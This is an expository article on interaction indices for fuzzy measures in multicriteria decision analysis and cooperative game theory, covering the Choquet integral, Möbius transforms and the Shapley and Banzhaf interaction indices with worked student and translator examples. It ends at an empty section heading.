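# Interaction indices for fuzzy measures: Shapley, Banzhaf and related measures of how two criteria depend on each other

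## Weights on groups of criteria, and what it means for two criteria to interact

An interaction index is a number that measures how two criteria in a decision depend on each other, that is, whether doing well on both counts for more or less than the two successes count for separately. Interaction indices are used in multicriteria decision analysis, which studies how people can rank options (such as job candidates or rail routes) on several criteria at once, and in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can win by acting together. The mathematics is the same in both fields, with criteria in place of players, and starts from a function that assigns a weight to every group of criteria or players as well as to each individual one.

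Decision analysts call this function a fuzzy measure, the name Michio Sugeno gave it in his 1974 thesis, or a capacity, after earlier work by the mathematician Gustave Choquet. In 1993 Murofushi and Soneda proposed summarizing a capacity with one signed number for each pair of criteria. Guillermo Owen had already given the same formula for games in 1972. Other formulas can give different values for the same pair, and even different signs. All of these formulas average the same simple quantity, which is calculated directly from the weights.

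### Where a weighted sum runs out

The usual way to combine scores on several criteria is to take a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two criteria, scored from 0 to 1, with weights w₁ and w₂. An option that scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second gets a total of w₁, and an option with the reverse scores gets w₂. Some decision makers need both qualities at once, such as an employer looking for a translator who must know two languages. Either quality alone should then count for almost nothing, so both weights should be close to 0, which is impossible if they add up to 1. A decision maker who is satisfied with either quality would want both weights close to 1, which is also impossible.

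Grabisch and Roubens, in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, illustrate this with three decision makers who consider the two criteria equally important. All three prefer an option that is good on both criteria to one that is good on neither, but they differ on how to rate options that are good on only one. The criteria are complementary for a person who rates these options the same as one that fails on both, and substitutable (many authors say redundant) for a person who rates them the same as one that succeeds on both. Only someone who rates them about halfway between can use a weighted sum.

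Rescaling each criterion nonlinearly before adding does not help either. Marichal, in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral*, gives an example with four students, marked out of 20 in statistics, probability and algebra. Student a has 19, 15 and 18, and student b has 19, 18 and 15. Student c has 11, 15 and 18, and student d has 11, 18 and 15. The examiner regards statistics and probability as partial substitutes. For a student who is good at statistics, algebra matters more than probability, so a beats b. For a student who is weak at statistics, probability matters more, so d beats c. But a and b have the same statistics mark, as do c and d, and the two pairs differ in the same way in probability and algebra. A score that adds one term per subject, even a nonlinear one, therefore cannot put both a above b and d above c.

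### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity μ on a set N of criteria gives each group of criteria a weight between 0 and 1. The empty group has weight 0, the whole set has weight 1, and the weight never falls when a criterion joins a group. If the weight of every group is the sum of the weights of its individual criteria, the capacity is additive and can be written as a list of one weight per criterion. A game also assigns a number to each group, with 0 for the empty group, but that number can fall when a criterion joins, and the whole set's number need not be 1.

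In *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008) define the weight of a group of criteria as the value of an imaginary option that is good on every criterion in the group and neutral on all the others. On their scale, an option that is neutral on every criterion has a value of 0 and one that is good on every criterion has a value of 1, so a group weighs 0.6 if its imaginary option has a value of 0.6. One can ask a decision maker to judge this value.

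*The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, a 1996 survey by Grabisch, gives the example of a school that favours science but wants to reward students without weak points. Ordinary weights in the ratio 3:3:2 for mathematics, physics and literature rank a student with a poor literature mark first. Grabisch keeps this ratio for the single subjects (0.45, 0.45 and 0.3) and adds weights for pairs. Mathematics and physics together get only 0.5, because a student who is good at one is usually good at the other. Literature together with either science gets 0.9, which is more than the 0.75 their separate weights add up to.

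The Choquet integral is the standard rule for turning such weights and a set of marks into one score. It takes the marks from lowest to highest, starting from zero, and multiplies each increase by the weight of the group of criteria whose marks reach the higher value. Student A has 18 in mathematics, 16 in physics and 10 in literature. All three subjects reach 10, which gives 10 × 1 = 10. Only mathematics and physics reach 16, which adds 6 × 0.5 = 3. Only mathematics reaches 18, which adds 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. The total is 13.9.

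| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted sum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.62 | 14.9 |

Student C now comes first, as the school wished. But a plain weighted sum with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 also ranks C first, then A, then B (14.7, 14.2 and 13.8), if the school gives up its official preference for science. This makes the example a little weaker than it looks. No weighted sum gives the ranking the examiner wanted for Marichal's four students, but the school's capacity does. With statistics, probability and algebra in place of mathematics, physics and literature, the scores are 18.15 for a, 16.95 for b, 15.95 for d and 15.5 for c.

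There are other ways to extend a weighted sum, but Marichal proves that the Choquet integral is the only rule with the following four properties. The score depends linearly on the capacity. It never falls when a mark rises. If all marks are rescaled in the same way, for example from a 20-point to a 100-point scale, the score is rescaled with them. An option that is perfect on one group of criteria and scores zero elsewhere receives exactly that group's weight. Because of the scale condition, a mark on one criterion must be comparable with a mark on any other. If the algebra examiner never gives more than 18 and the statistics examiner gives 20 for the same excellence, someone has to put their marks on a common scale before ordering them from lowest to highest makes sense.

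### The Möbius transform and k-additive capacities

The Möbius transform m sorts a capacity into what each group contributes over and above its smaller subgroups. For a single criterion it is just the weight, m(i) = μ(i). For a pair it is m(ij) = μ(ij) − μ(i) − μ(j). In general,

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) μ(T), with the sum running over all subgroups T of S,

and adding up m over all subgroups of S gives μ(S) back. Game theorists call these numbers dividends. In the school, mathematics and physics have m = 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.4, and literature with either science has 0.9 − 0.75 = +0.15. The single subjects and the pairs together make 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the group of all three must have m = −0.1 to bring the total down to 1.

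The Choquet integral is the sum, over all groups S, of m(S) times the lowest mark within S. For student A, the single subjects contribute 8.1 + 7.2 + 3, the two sciences together contribute −0.4 × 16, each of the two pairs with literature contributes 0.15 × 10, and all three subjects together contribute −0.1 × 10. The total is 13.9, as before.

*Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) counts 2ⁿ − 2 values in a full capacity on n criteria. For ten criteria that is 1,022, more than a decision maker can be expected to supply. The usual remedy is to set the Möbius transform m to zero on larger groups. A capacity is k-additive if m is zero on every group of more than k criteria and non-zero on at least one group of exactly k. With k = 1 the capacity is additive. With k = 2, as *RIGA* (2023) notes, it needs only one value per criterion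 and one per pair, which is (n² + n)/2 in all, or 55 for ten criteria.

The school's capacity is 3-additive, but only just. If literature with either science weighed 0.85 instead of 0.9, the pairs would have m = −0.4, +0.1 and +0.1, the triple would have zero, and the capacity would be 2-additive. For such capacities Grabisch and Roubens rewrite the Choquet integral so that one can read the behaviour off the formula:

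C(x) = Σ I_ij · min(x_i, x_j) over pairs with I_ij > 0
 + Σ |I_ij| · max(x_i, x_j) over pairs with I_ij < 0
 + Σ x_i · (φ_i − ½ Σ_j |I_ij|) over single criteria.

Here I_ij is the interaction of the pair, which equals m(ij) in a 2-additive capacity, and φ_i is the overall weight of criterion i, equal to μ(i) plus half the sum of its interactions. In the adjusted school the overall weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the score becomes 0.4 × the better science mark, plus 0.1 × the lower of mathematics and literature, plus 0.1 × the lower of physics and literature, plus 0.05 × mathematics, 0.05 × physics and 0.3 × literature. Student A still gets 13.9. Most of what the sciences contribute now comes from the higher science mark, so the two subjects act as substitutes. *BACQ* (2024), a proposal for benchmarking quantum computers, combines its scores in this 2-additive way and explains that a min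 term lets the worse score offset the better one, while a max term lets the better score make up for the worse.

### What one criterion does to the added weight of another

Roy's *À propos de la signification des dépendances entre critères* gives a simple example of interaction between two criteria. A decision maker values an option at 0.9 times its better quality plus 0.1 times its worse one. An extra point on quality 1 is worth 0.9 when quality 2 is lower than quality 1, but only 0.1 when quality 2 is higher, a change of −0.8. The capacity gives the same result, since each quality alone weighs 0.9 and both together weigh 1, and 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8.

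With more than two criteria the same comparison has to allow for whatever else is already present. Call the group T of other criteria that are present the context. The marginal interaction of i and j in context T is

Δij μ(T) = [μ(T∪ij) − μ(T∪i)] − [μ(T∪j) − μ(T)].

The left bracket is the weight j adds to T∪i, and the right bracket is the weight j adds to T alone. So Δij μ(T) is how much the presence of i changes the weight j adds. It expands to μ(T∪ij) − μ(T∪i) − μ(T∪j) + μ(T), which stays the same if i and j are swapped. If the value is positive, each criterion adds more weight to T when the other is present, and if it is negative, each adds less.

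The difference μ(ij) − μ(i) − μ(j) is the marginal interaction of i and j in the empty context, T = ∅. With two criteria this is the only context, but with n criteria there are 2ⁿ⁻², so for ten criteria the difference covers one context out of 256. Grabisch warns that the weights of the larger groups containing both criteria matter as well. In the school example they matter little, since the marginal interaction of mathematics and physics is −0.4 without literature and −0.5 with it.

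They matter a great deal in the following capacity on four criteria, the four-criteria example. A single criterion weighs 0, any two or any three criteria weigh 0.6, and all four weigh 1. Every criterion has the same standing, since only the size of a group counts. Marichal, in *Aggregation of interacting criteria by means of the discrete Choquet integral*, shows that for capacities of this sort the Choquet integral puts fixed weights on the ranked marks, whichever subjects they come from. The weight of each rank is the jump in μ from one group size to the next. The jump from three criteria to four is 0.4 and goes to the worst mark. The jump from one to two is 0.6 and goes to the second-best. The other jumps are zero. The score is therefore

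0.4 × the worst mark + 0.6 × the second-best mark.

For any pair of criteria, the marginal interaction with no other criterion present is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +0.6, so the two are complements. With one other present it is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6, which makes them substitutes. With both others present it is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = +0.4, so they are complements again.

These signs correspond to observable choices. For example, one student might have marks of 10 and 10 in the first two subjects and another 4 and 18, while both have the same marks in the third and fourth.

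| Marks in subjects 3 and 4 | Marginal interaction of subjects 1 and 2 | Score of the student with 10 and 10 | Score of the student with 4 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | +0.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 18 and 0 | −0.6 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 18 and 18 | +0.4 | 14.8 | 12.4 |

The balanced student ranks higher if the two subjects are complements, but the lopsided student ranks higher if they are substitutes, because one high mark in the pair is then enough to supply the second-best mark overall.

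Such swings come from the Möbius transform m of groups of three or more criteria. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, show that Δij μ(T) equals the sum of m over all groups made of i, j and any subset of T, including the empty set. In the four-criteria example, m is 0.6 for every pair, −1.2 for every triple and 2.2 for the full set. One extra criterion adds one triple (0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6), and two extra criteria add two triples and the full set (0.6 − 2.4 + 2.2 = +0.4). In a 2-additive capacity, m is zero for all groups of three or more, so the marginal interaction is m(ij) in every context and any average of it is also m(ij). The choice of average therefore matters only when some group of three or more criteria has a nonzero m.

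### Three things that go by the name of dependence

In this literature, "dependence" can mean correlation between scores, complementarity or substitution in the capacity, or preferential dependence. Interaction indices measure complementarity and substitution, which are easy to confuse with the other two.

Correlation is a property of the options being evaluated. If students who do well in statistics tend to do well in probability, the two columns of marks are correlated, whatever the examiner thinks of either subject. Complementarity and substitution depend on the decision maker's opinion about how much the criteria matter, so, as Marichal points out, they can't be found in the table of marks. Yet Marichal also writes in the same paper that a positive correlation "must" appear in the capacity as a negative interaction. The reason is that if statistics and probability both largely measure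 mathematical talent, a weighted sum counts that talent twice, and a pair weight below the sum of the two single weights partly corrects for this. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) gives the same reason for using the Choquet integral to rank countries.

Correlated criteria need not interact. Roy's counterexample is a choice between routes for a high-speed railway line. Construction cost and travellers' time savings both depend on the length of the route, so they may well be correlated. But the cost concerns the investor and the time savings concern the travellers, so including both criteria doesn't count anything twice. The shared factor creates neither redundancy nor synergy, and a model of preferences can properly ignore it. Roy adds that a correlation may hold only for the particular set of options being considered, which makes it a weak basis for conclusions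 about what somebody values.

Assigning negative interaction to correlated criteria is better understood as a policy that an analyst may adopt. *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices* (2020) adopts it explicitly. Its method takes no information from the decision maker and looks for a capacity that offsets the correlations in the data. The signs of the resulting interactions describe a correction for overlap, and may or may not also describe anyone's preferences. Rolland and Cugliari (2018), in *Interaction or Correlation*, raise the related concern that correlated data can affect a capacity even when the analyst did ask the decision maker.

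Preferential dependence is a property of choices, present when the score two options share on one criterion affects which of them a person prefers. Roy's example is a manager hiring for a technical team. One candidate has excellent training but raises some doubts about fitting in, and the other has good training and raises no doubts. The manager may prefer the better-trained candidate if both have one year of experience, but the one who fits in if both have five. The same pattern appears in Marichal's examiner example and in the student table for the four-criteria example, where a shared 18 in the third subject reverses the ranking.

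Within the Choquet model, preferential dependence of this kind requires some interaction, because an additive capacity gives a weighted sum, in which scores shared by two options cancel. But criteria can interact without being preferentially dependent. Roy's definition needs at least three criteria, two to trade off against each other and another to hold in common. With only two, a decision maker can treat them as perfect complements, scoring every option by its worse mark, and have no preferential dependence under this definition. In Roy's case with weights 0.9 and 0.1, a common score on one quality changes how strongly the decision maker prefers one option to another, but it never reverses the preference.

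In practice the three often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them. In *On the interest of interacting criteria in MCDA*, Labreuche gives two rules for assessing students: languages matter more than statistics for those who are good at mathematics, and statistics matters more for those who are bad at it. These rules produce a reversal of preference, hence preferential dependence, and a suitable capacity can represent it. Labreuche nevertheless traces all of this to the correlation between marks in mathematics and statistics.

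### Averaging the added weight of a single criterion

A capacity gives each pair of criteria a separate marginal interaction in every context, so getting one number per pair requires some way of averaging. Game theorists met the same problem earlier with single players. Marichal points out in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid* that the weight μ(i) on its own can mislead, because a criterion may weigh nothing alone and still add a great deal to many groups. This is true of all four criteria in the four-criteria example. It makes more sense to average what criterion i adds to each group T that lacks it, μ(T∪i) − μ(T).

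The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed for games in 1953, gives every group size equal weight. One averages the added weight over all groups of size 0, then over all groups of size 1, and so on up to size n − 1, and then averages those n results:

φ_i = Σ (n − t − 1)! t! / n! · [μ(T∪i) − μ(T)], over all T without i, where t is the size of T.

The Banzhaf value gives every group equal weight, whatever its size:

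φᴮ_i = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ · Σ [μ(T∪i) − μ(T)], over all T without i.

In the four-criteria example, a criterion adds 0 to the empty group, 0.6 to any single criterion, 0 to any pair and 0.4 to the other three together. The Shapley value averages these four numbers, giving (0 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.4)/4 = 0.25. The Banzhaf value averages over all eight groups of the other criteria. One group is empty, three have one criterion, three have two and one has three, so the value is (0 + 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0 + 0.4)/8 = 0.275. The 0.6 has more weight in the Banzhaf value because three of the eight groups have one criterion.

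The four Shapley values add up to 1, the weight of the whole set, while the four Banzhaf values add up to 1.1. Adding up to the weight of the whole set is called efficiency. The Shapley value is the only way of scoring single criteria that is efficient, is linear in the capacity, treats criteria equally whatever their labels, and gives zero to any criterion that never adds anything.

In Grabisch's school example, literature has the smallest weight on its own, 0.3 against 0.45 for each science, but the largest Shapley value, 0.42 against 0.29. The school wanted to favour science, but the pair weights it chose to reward balanced students made literature the most important subject by this measure.

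Grabisch and colleagues interpret the two averages as expected values. Suppose a criterion joins a random group of the others. Its expected added weight is the Banzhaf value if every possible group is equally likely. It is the Shapley value if every group size is equally likely and every group of a given size is equally likely. Averaging the marginal interaction Δij μ(T) of a pair in these two ways gives the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices, respectively.

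## The Shapley interaction index, which gives every group size equal weight

The Shapley interaction index averages the marginal interactions of a pair as the Shapley value averages added weights, first within each size of context and then over the sizes. In the four-criteria example, the index of any pair is (0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or about +0.133, so on this measure any two of the criteria are mild complements. For n criteria the formula is

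The Shapley interaction index of criteria i and j is I_ij = Σ (n − t − 2)! t! / (n − 1)! · Δij μ(T), where the sum is over all sets T that contain neither i nor j, and t is the size of T.

The factorials only spread the weight evenly over the sizes. With ten criteria, a context can have from zero to eight members, and each of these nine sizes gets a ninth of the weight. The empty context is the only one of its size, so it gets the full ninth. There are 70 contexts with four members, so each gets 1/630.

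Putting the criteria in random order gives the same weights, if the pair counts as a single item and the context is whatever comes before it. In the four-criteria example there are three items and six possible orders. The pair comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two.

### A formula found twice

In *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, Owen (1972) introduced the multilinear extension, the expected weight of a random group that each player joins independently with its own probability. He did so partly to help compute the values of large games. The article also contains the average above for a pair of players, and according to *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010), he called it the "co-value" of the pair.

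Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda reached the formula by a different route. Engineers in Japan had been using capacities since Sugeno's thesis and noticed early on that these could represent some kind of interaction, but nobody had defined it. Murofushi and Soneda presented a definition in a Japanese-language paper at a symposium in Sapporo in May 1993. Marichal and Roubens report in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games* that they borrowed concepts from multiattribute utility theory, which studies how to represent preferences between options with several attributes. They interpreted the index as the average value added by putting two criteria together. Grabisch extended it to groups of any size in 1997.

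Two years later, Grabisch and Roubens gave the index its first set of axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). They wrote that, as far as they knew, interaction had "never been considered in cooperative game theory", although they cited Owen's 1972 article for the multilinear extension. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (2006), Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal wrote that the first attempt to consider interaction was probably Owen's. Fujimoto repeated this in a 2014 survey, *Cooperative Game as Non-Additive Measure*.

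People reached the formula from two starting points, but this counts only slightly in its favour, because Murofushi had already pointed out the link between multicriteria decisions and cooperative games in 1992. Shapley's weights were therefore an obvious choice for him.

### Groups of three or more

The marginal interaction of three criteria i, j and k is the change that k makes to the marginal interaction of i and j:

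Δijk μ(T) = Δij μ(T∪k) − Δij μ(T).

The Shapley interaction index of a triple is the same whichever of the three criteria is added to the other two. In the four-criteria example, if the fourth criterion is absent, adding the third lowers the marginal interaction of the first two from +0.6 to −0.6, a change of −1.2. If the fourth is present, adding the third raises it from −0.6 to +0.4, a change of +1.0. The index of the triple is the average of these two changes, −0.1.

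For a group S with s members, the marginal interaction is the alternating sum

Δ_S μ(T) = Σ (−1)^(s−l) μ(T∪L), over all subgroups L of S, where l is the size of L,

and the index is

The Shapley interaction index of a group of criteria S is I(S) = Σ (n − t − s)! t! / (n − s + 1)! · Δ_S μ(T), where the sum runs over all groups T that share no member with S. Here n is the total number of criteria, s and t are the sizes of S and T, and Δ_S μ(T) is the discrete derivative of the fuzzy measure μ with respect to S at T.

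For a single criterion, this index is the Shapley value. For a group of three or more, Fujimoto and colleagues interpret an index of zero as meaning that the members do not, on average, interact *simultaneously*. They can still depend on one another in other ways. In the version of the school's capacity where literature with either science has a weight of 0.85, the index for all three subjects is zero, but mathematics and physics are still substitutes, with an index of −0.4.

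The formula is much shorter when written with the Möbius transform:

I(S) = Σ m(T) / (t − s + 1), over all groups T that contain S, where t is now the size of T.

The fraction is the probability that m(T) enters the marginal interaction of S. This happens only if the other t − s members of T are already in the context, which means they all come before S in the random order. S must therefore be last among t − s + 1 items, and the chance of that is 1/(t − s + 1). For a pair in the four-criteria example, the pair itself, the two triples that contain it and the full set give 0.6 − 1.2/2 − 1.2/2 + 2.2/3 = 0.133, as before.

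In a k-additive capacity, the index is therefore zero for every group of more than k criteria and equals m for every group of exactly k. The school's original capacity is 3-additive with m = −0.1 for the triple, so each pair's index is its own m minus 0.05, which gives −0.45 for mathematics and physics and +0.10 for literature with either science.

| Group size in the four-criteria example | Weight μ | Möbius transform m | Shapley interaction index |
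|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Grabisch and colleagues show how to recover m(S) from the indices of S and all the larger groups that contain it. The value of m(S) is a weighted sum of these indices, and the weights are the Bernoulli numbers: 1 for S itself, −1/2 for groups with one extra member, 1/6 for two, 0 for three, −1/30 for four, and so on. For a pair in the example, the sum is 0.133 + ½ × 0.2 + 2.2/6 = 0.6. The full list of indices therefore determines the capacity, but a list that stops at pairs usually does not.

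### What the size of the number means

For a capacity, the index of a pair lies between −1 and 1. This is because the index is an average of marginal interactions, and each marginal interaction is the difference between two added weights that each lie between 0 and 1.

An index of +1 requires a marginal interaction of +1 in every context. This happens only if every group that contains both criteria weighs 1 and every other group weighs 0. The Choquet integral is then the lower of the two scores, as for an employer who cares only that a translator knows both languages. An index of −1 requires every group that contains at least one of the two criteria to weigh 1 and every other group to weigh 0. The Choquet integral is then the higher of the two scores.

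The index of a pair therefore cannot be near ±1 when several criteria matter. Someone who judges students by the worst of four marks treats the subjects as perfect complements, but each pair has an index of only 1/3, because the two subjects are worth nothing unless the other two are also present. When only the size of a group counts, most terms of the average cancel, and the index of each pair equals the weight of the worst mark minus the weight of the best mark, divided by n − 1. With four criteria, this cannot exceed 1/3, so the +0.133 in the four-criteria example is 40% of the maximum for a capacity of this kind. The limits of ±1 do not apply to groups of more than two criteria, as the 2.2 in the table shows.

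In their work on the Choquet integral, Grabisch and Roubens define a criterion as a veto if the overall score can never exceed the score on that criterion. Every group without the veto then has weight 0, and the veto's interaction with every other criterion is zero or positive. If instead the overall score can never fall below the score on a criterion, that criterion is a "favor", and its interactions are all zero or negative. However, a criterion can have only positive interactions without being a veto.

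Grabisch and colleagues prove that the index also equals an average effect on the Choquet integral when the scores on all the other criteria are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the four-criteria example, the overall score is 0.4 times the worst mark plus 0.6 times the second-best. If the marks in subjects 3 and 4 are distributed this way, the lower of them is 1/3 on average and the higher is 2/3. The average overall score then depends on the first two subjects as follows.

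| Marks in subjects 1 and 2 | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 = 0.733 |

Raising subject 1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 if subject 2 is at 0, and 0.333 if subject 2 is at 1. The index is the difference, 0.133. It describes the capacity, and the average effect could differ in an actual class because real marks are rarely uniform or independent.

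### What each of the 1999 axioms contributes

Marginal interactions can be averaged in infinitely many ways, and it isn't obvious why interaction should be an average of them. Grabisch and Roubens address both points. They start with an arbitrary function that assigns a number to every group, then add one condition at a time. They state the conditions for all games rather than only for capacities, because the sum of two capacities gives the whole set a weight of 2 and so is not a capacity.

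The first condition, linearity, requires that the index of a sum of two games be the sum of their indices, and that doubling all weights double the index. If two examiners average their capacities, for example, the index of the result is the average of their own indices. The index of a group must then be a sum of the weights of all groups, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. For a pair among four criteria, there are 15 coefficients, one for each non-empty group, and linearity does not restrict their values.

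The dummy axiom removes most of this freedom. A dummy criterion adds exactly its own weight to every group it joins. The axiom requires its individual index to equal that weight, and the index of any larger group that contains it to be zero. For example, suppose there are four criteria and a group is worth 1 if it contains criteria 2, 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Criterion 1 never adds anything, so the index of the pair {1,2} must be zero. Only {2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4} are worth 1, so their coefficients in that index must sum to zero. Criterion 1 also adds nothing if a group is worth 1 whenever it contains criteria 2 and 3. Four groups are then worth 1, including the previous two, so the coefficients of the other two, {2,3} and {1,2,3}, must also sum to zero.

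Repeating this for smaller and smaller groups shows that adding criterion 1 or criterion 2 to a group always reverses the sign of the coefficient. The weights of T∪12, T∪1, T∪2 and T must therefore have coefficients p, −p, −p and p, so these terms add up to p times the marginal interaction. This is probably the most useful step in the proof. Linearity and the idea that a dummy interacts with nothing imply that interaction consists of marginal interactions, so nobody has to assume it. This reduces the 15 free coefficients to four, one per context.

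Symmetry requires the index to stay the same when the criteria swap names. The coefficient p can then depend only on the size of the context, which leaves three coefficients for a pair among four criteria. These need not add up to 1 and can be negative, so an index that gives complements a minus sign would satisfy all three conditions.

The recursive axiom settles the rest by tying the index of a pair to the values of single criteria. Merge i and j into one criterion, which is either wholly present or wholly absent. Its value should be the value i has when j is not there at all, plus the value j has when i is not there, plus their interaction. So

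I_ij = value of the merged pair − value of i without j − value of j without i.

In the four-criteria example, criteria 1 and 2 merged into a pair weigh 0.6 alone, add 0.6 to either of the remaining criteria and add 0.4 to both together. The pair's Shapley value is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.533. Without criterion 2, the other three criteria have equal standing and a total weight of 0.6, so criterion 1 has a value of 0.2. Likewise, criterion 2 has a value of 0.2 without criterion 1. The interaction is 0.533 − 0.2 − 0.2 = +0.133.

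The axiom takes one criterion away before valuing the other because the ordinary Shapley values, which are 0.25 each for criteria 1 and 2 when all four are present, can't always be used to distinguish complements from substitutes. With only two criteria, the ordinary values always add up to 1 and the merged pair is always worth 1, so the difference would be zero in both cases.

Grabisch and Roubens also give a second version of the axiom and prove that it is equivalent to the first, given the other conditions. In this version, the interaction of i and j is the value of i when j is always present minus its value when j is absent. In the example, criterion 1 has a value of 1/3 when criterion 2 is always present and 0.2 when it is absent, so their interaction is again 0.133. This version extends easily to larger groups. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) restates the axiom in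 this form, with the interaction within a group equal to the interaction of the members other than j when j is present, minus their interaction when j is absent. For three of the four criteria, the interaction of the first two averages (−0.6 + 0.4)/2 = −0.1 when the third is always present and (0.6 − 0.6)/2 = 0 when it is absent, so the interaction of the triple is −0.1.

Under the recursive axiom, the coefficients for a group of s criteria among n are the same as those for a single criterion among n − s + 1. The value chosen for single criteria therefore determines the index for every group. The Shapley value gives the Shapley interaction index, and the Banzhaf value gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

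Fujimoto and colleagues describe the recursive axiom as rather technical and "tailor-made". They also point out that once the values of single criteria are known, this axiom alone determines the indices of all larger groups, so linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry are needed only for single criteria. The criticism seems fair. The equation for the merged pair is easy to understand, but it comes close to defining interaction, and *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) mentions that one can use it as a definition, so a person who doubts the index can doubt the equation for the same reasons.

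### Partnerships in place of recursion

The 2006 characterisation by Fujimoto and colleagues avoids recursion by using conditions that apply to special kinds of games, where it is fairly clear what value the index should take.

One of these conditions, the k-monotonicity axiom, requires the index to be zero or positive for every group of two to k criteria in a k-monotone game. A game is k-monotone if no group of two to k criteria has a negative marginal interaction in any context, so no two criteria ever act as substitutes. Suppose any one of three criteria weighs 0, any two weigh 0.5 and all three weigh 1. The marginal interaction of any pair is 0.5 without the third criterion and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 with it, so the game is 2-monotone. It is not 3-monotone, because the marginal interaction of the triple is the difference between these two values, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The axiom therefore requires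 the index of each pair to be zero or positive but does not restrict the index of the triple.

Some capacities are k-monotone for every k. Fujimoto's example is belief functions, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports each event in a set. Their Möbius transform is never negative, so no group can have a negative index under this axiom.

Together with the other conditions, the axiom ensures that no context has negative weight. For each context, Fujimoto and colleagues construct a suitably monotone game in which the marginal interaction of S is 1 in that context and 0 in all others. The index of S in this game equals the weight of the context, which therefore cannot be negative. The index with reversed signs satisfied the first three axioms of 1999 but violates this one.

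Another condition concerns partnerships, which are groups whose members add nothing to any outside group until all of them are present. Suppose an employer judges translators on French, German and experience. Either language alone weighs nothing, the two together weigh 0.4, experience weighs 0.6, and all three weigh 1. Neither language adds anything without the other, with or without experience, so the two form a partnership. It is also a dummy partnership, because the pair adds its own weight of 0.4 whether or not experience is present.

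The dummy partnership axiom requires the index of French and German to be this 0.4, and the index of all three criteria together to be 0. The axiom also sets the scale of the index. In a game where a group is worth 1 if it contains S and 0 otherwise, S is a dummy partnership worth 1, so its index must be 1. Its marginal interaction is 1 in every context, so the weights of the contexts must add up to 1.

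Together with additivity (linearity without the rule about doubling), symmetry and the condition that a single criterion never has a negative value in a monotone game, these axioms define the class of cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices. Each index in this class is the expected marginal interaction in a randomly drawn context, where a context's probability depends only on the sizes of the sets involved. Without symmetry the class is wider, and an analyst could, for instance, give more probability to contexts that include mathematics.

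The narrower class is still large. It includes the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices and the chaining index of Marichal and Roubens. It also includes the Möbius transform, which puts all the probability on the empty context, and the co-Möbius transform, which puts it all on the context containing every other criterion. For a pair in the four-criteria example, the Möbius transform gives +0.6 and the co-Möbius transform +0.4, while an index that used only contexts of one criterion would give −0.6. All of these indices satisfy every axiom in the previous paragraph, so those axioms don't determine even the sign of the interaction.

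Reduced-partnership consistency narrows the choice. It requires the index of a partnership to equal the value of the single criterion formed by merging its members. Suppose the employer now thinks languages are worth more when a candidate has experience. French and German together weigh 0.2, experience weighs 0.4, and all three still weigh 1, while either language without the other adds nothing, as before. The languages are still a partnership, but no longer a dummy, since they add 0.2 without experience and 0.6 with it. If the employer replaces them with one criterion, "has both languages", its Shapley value is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. The axiom therefore requires the interaction of French and German to be 0.4 too.

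One language adds nothing without the other, so the marginal interaction of the two in any context is what the complete pair adds to that context. Measuring their interaction is therefore the same task as measuring the value of the merged criterion, and it would be odd to use different averages for them. The chaining index does use a different average and gives 0.467.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the Shapley interaction index is the only cardinal-probabilistic index that satisfies reduced-partnership consistency and, for single criteria, efficiency. They also prove that, given linearity, symmetry and the dummy partnership axiom, reduced-partnership consistency is equivalent to the recursive axiom. The 2006 theorem therefore identifies the same index as the 1999 theorem, using an equally strong condition. The newer condition is easier to justify because anyone can check it against a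 case like the translator's. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), which studies ways of explaining mathematical models, adopts the 2006 axioms for much the same reason.

The partnership condition also leads to the Möbius formula. Any capacity is a sum of simple games, one for each group T, in which a group is worth m(T) if it contains T and 0 otherwise. *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (2026) notes that a group is a partnership in such a game exactly when it lies entirely inside T or entirely outside it. If S lies inside T, merging S into one criterion leaves t − s + 1 indispensable criteria with equal standing, and efficiency gives each m(T)/(t − s + 1). If some member of S lies outside T, that member is a dummy and the index of S is zero. By linearity, the index of S in the original capacity is the sum of these shares.

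### The case for the index

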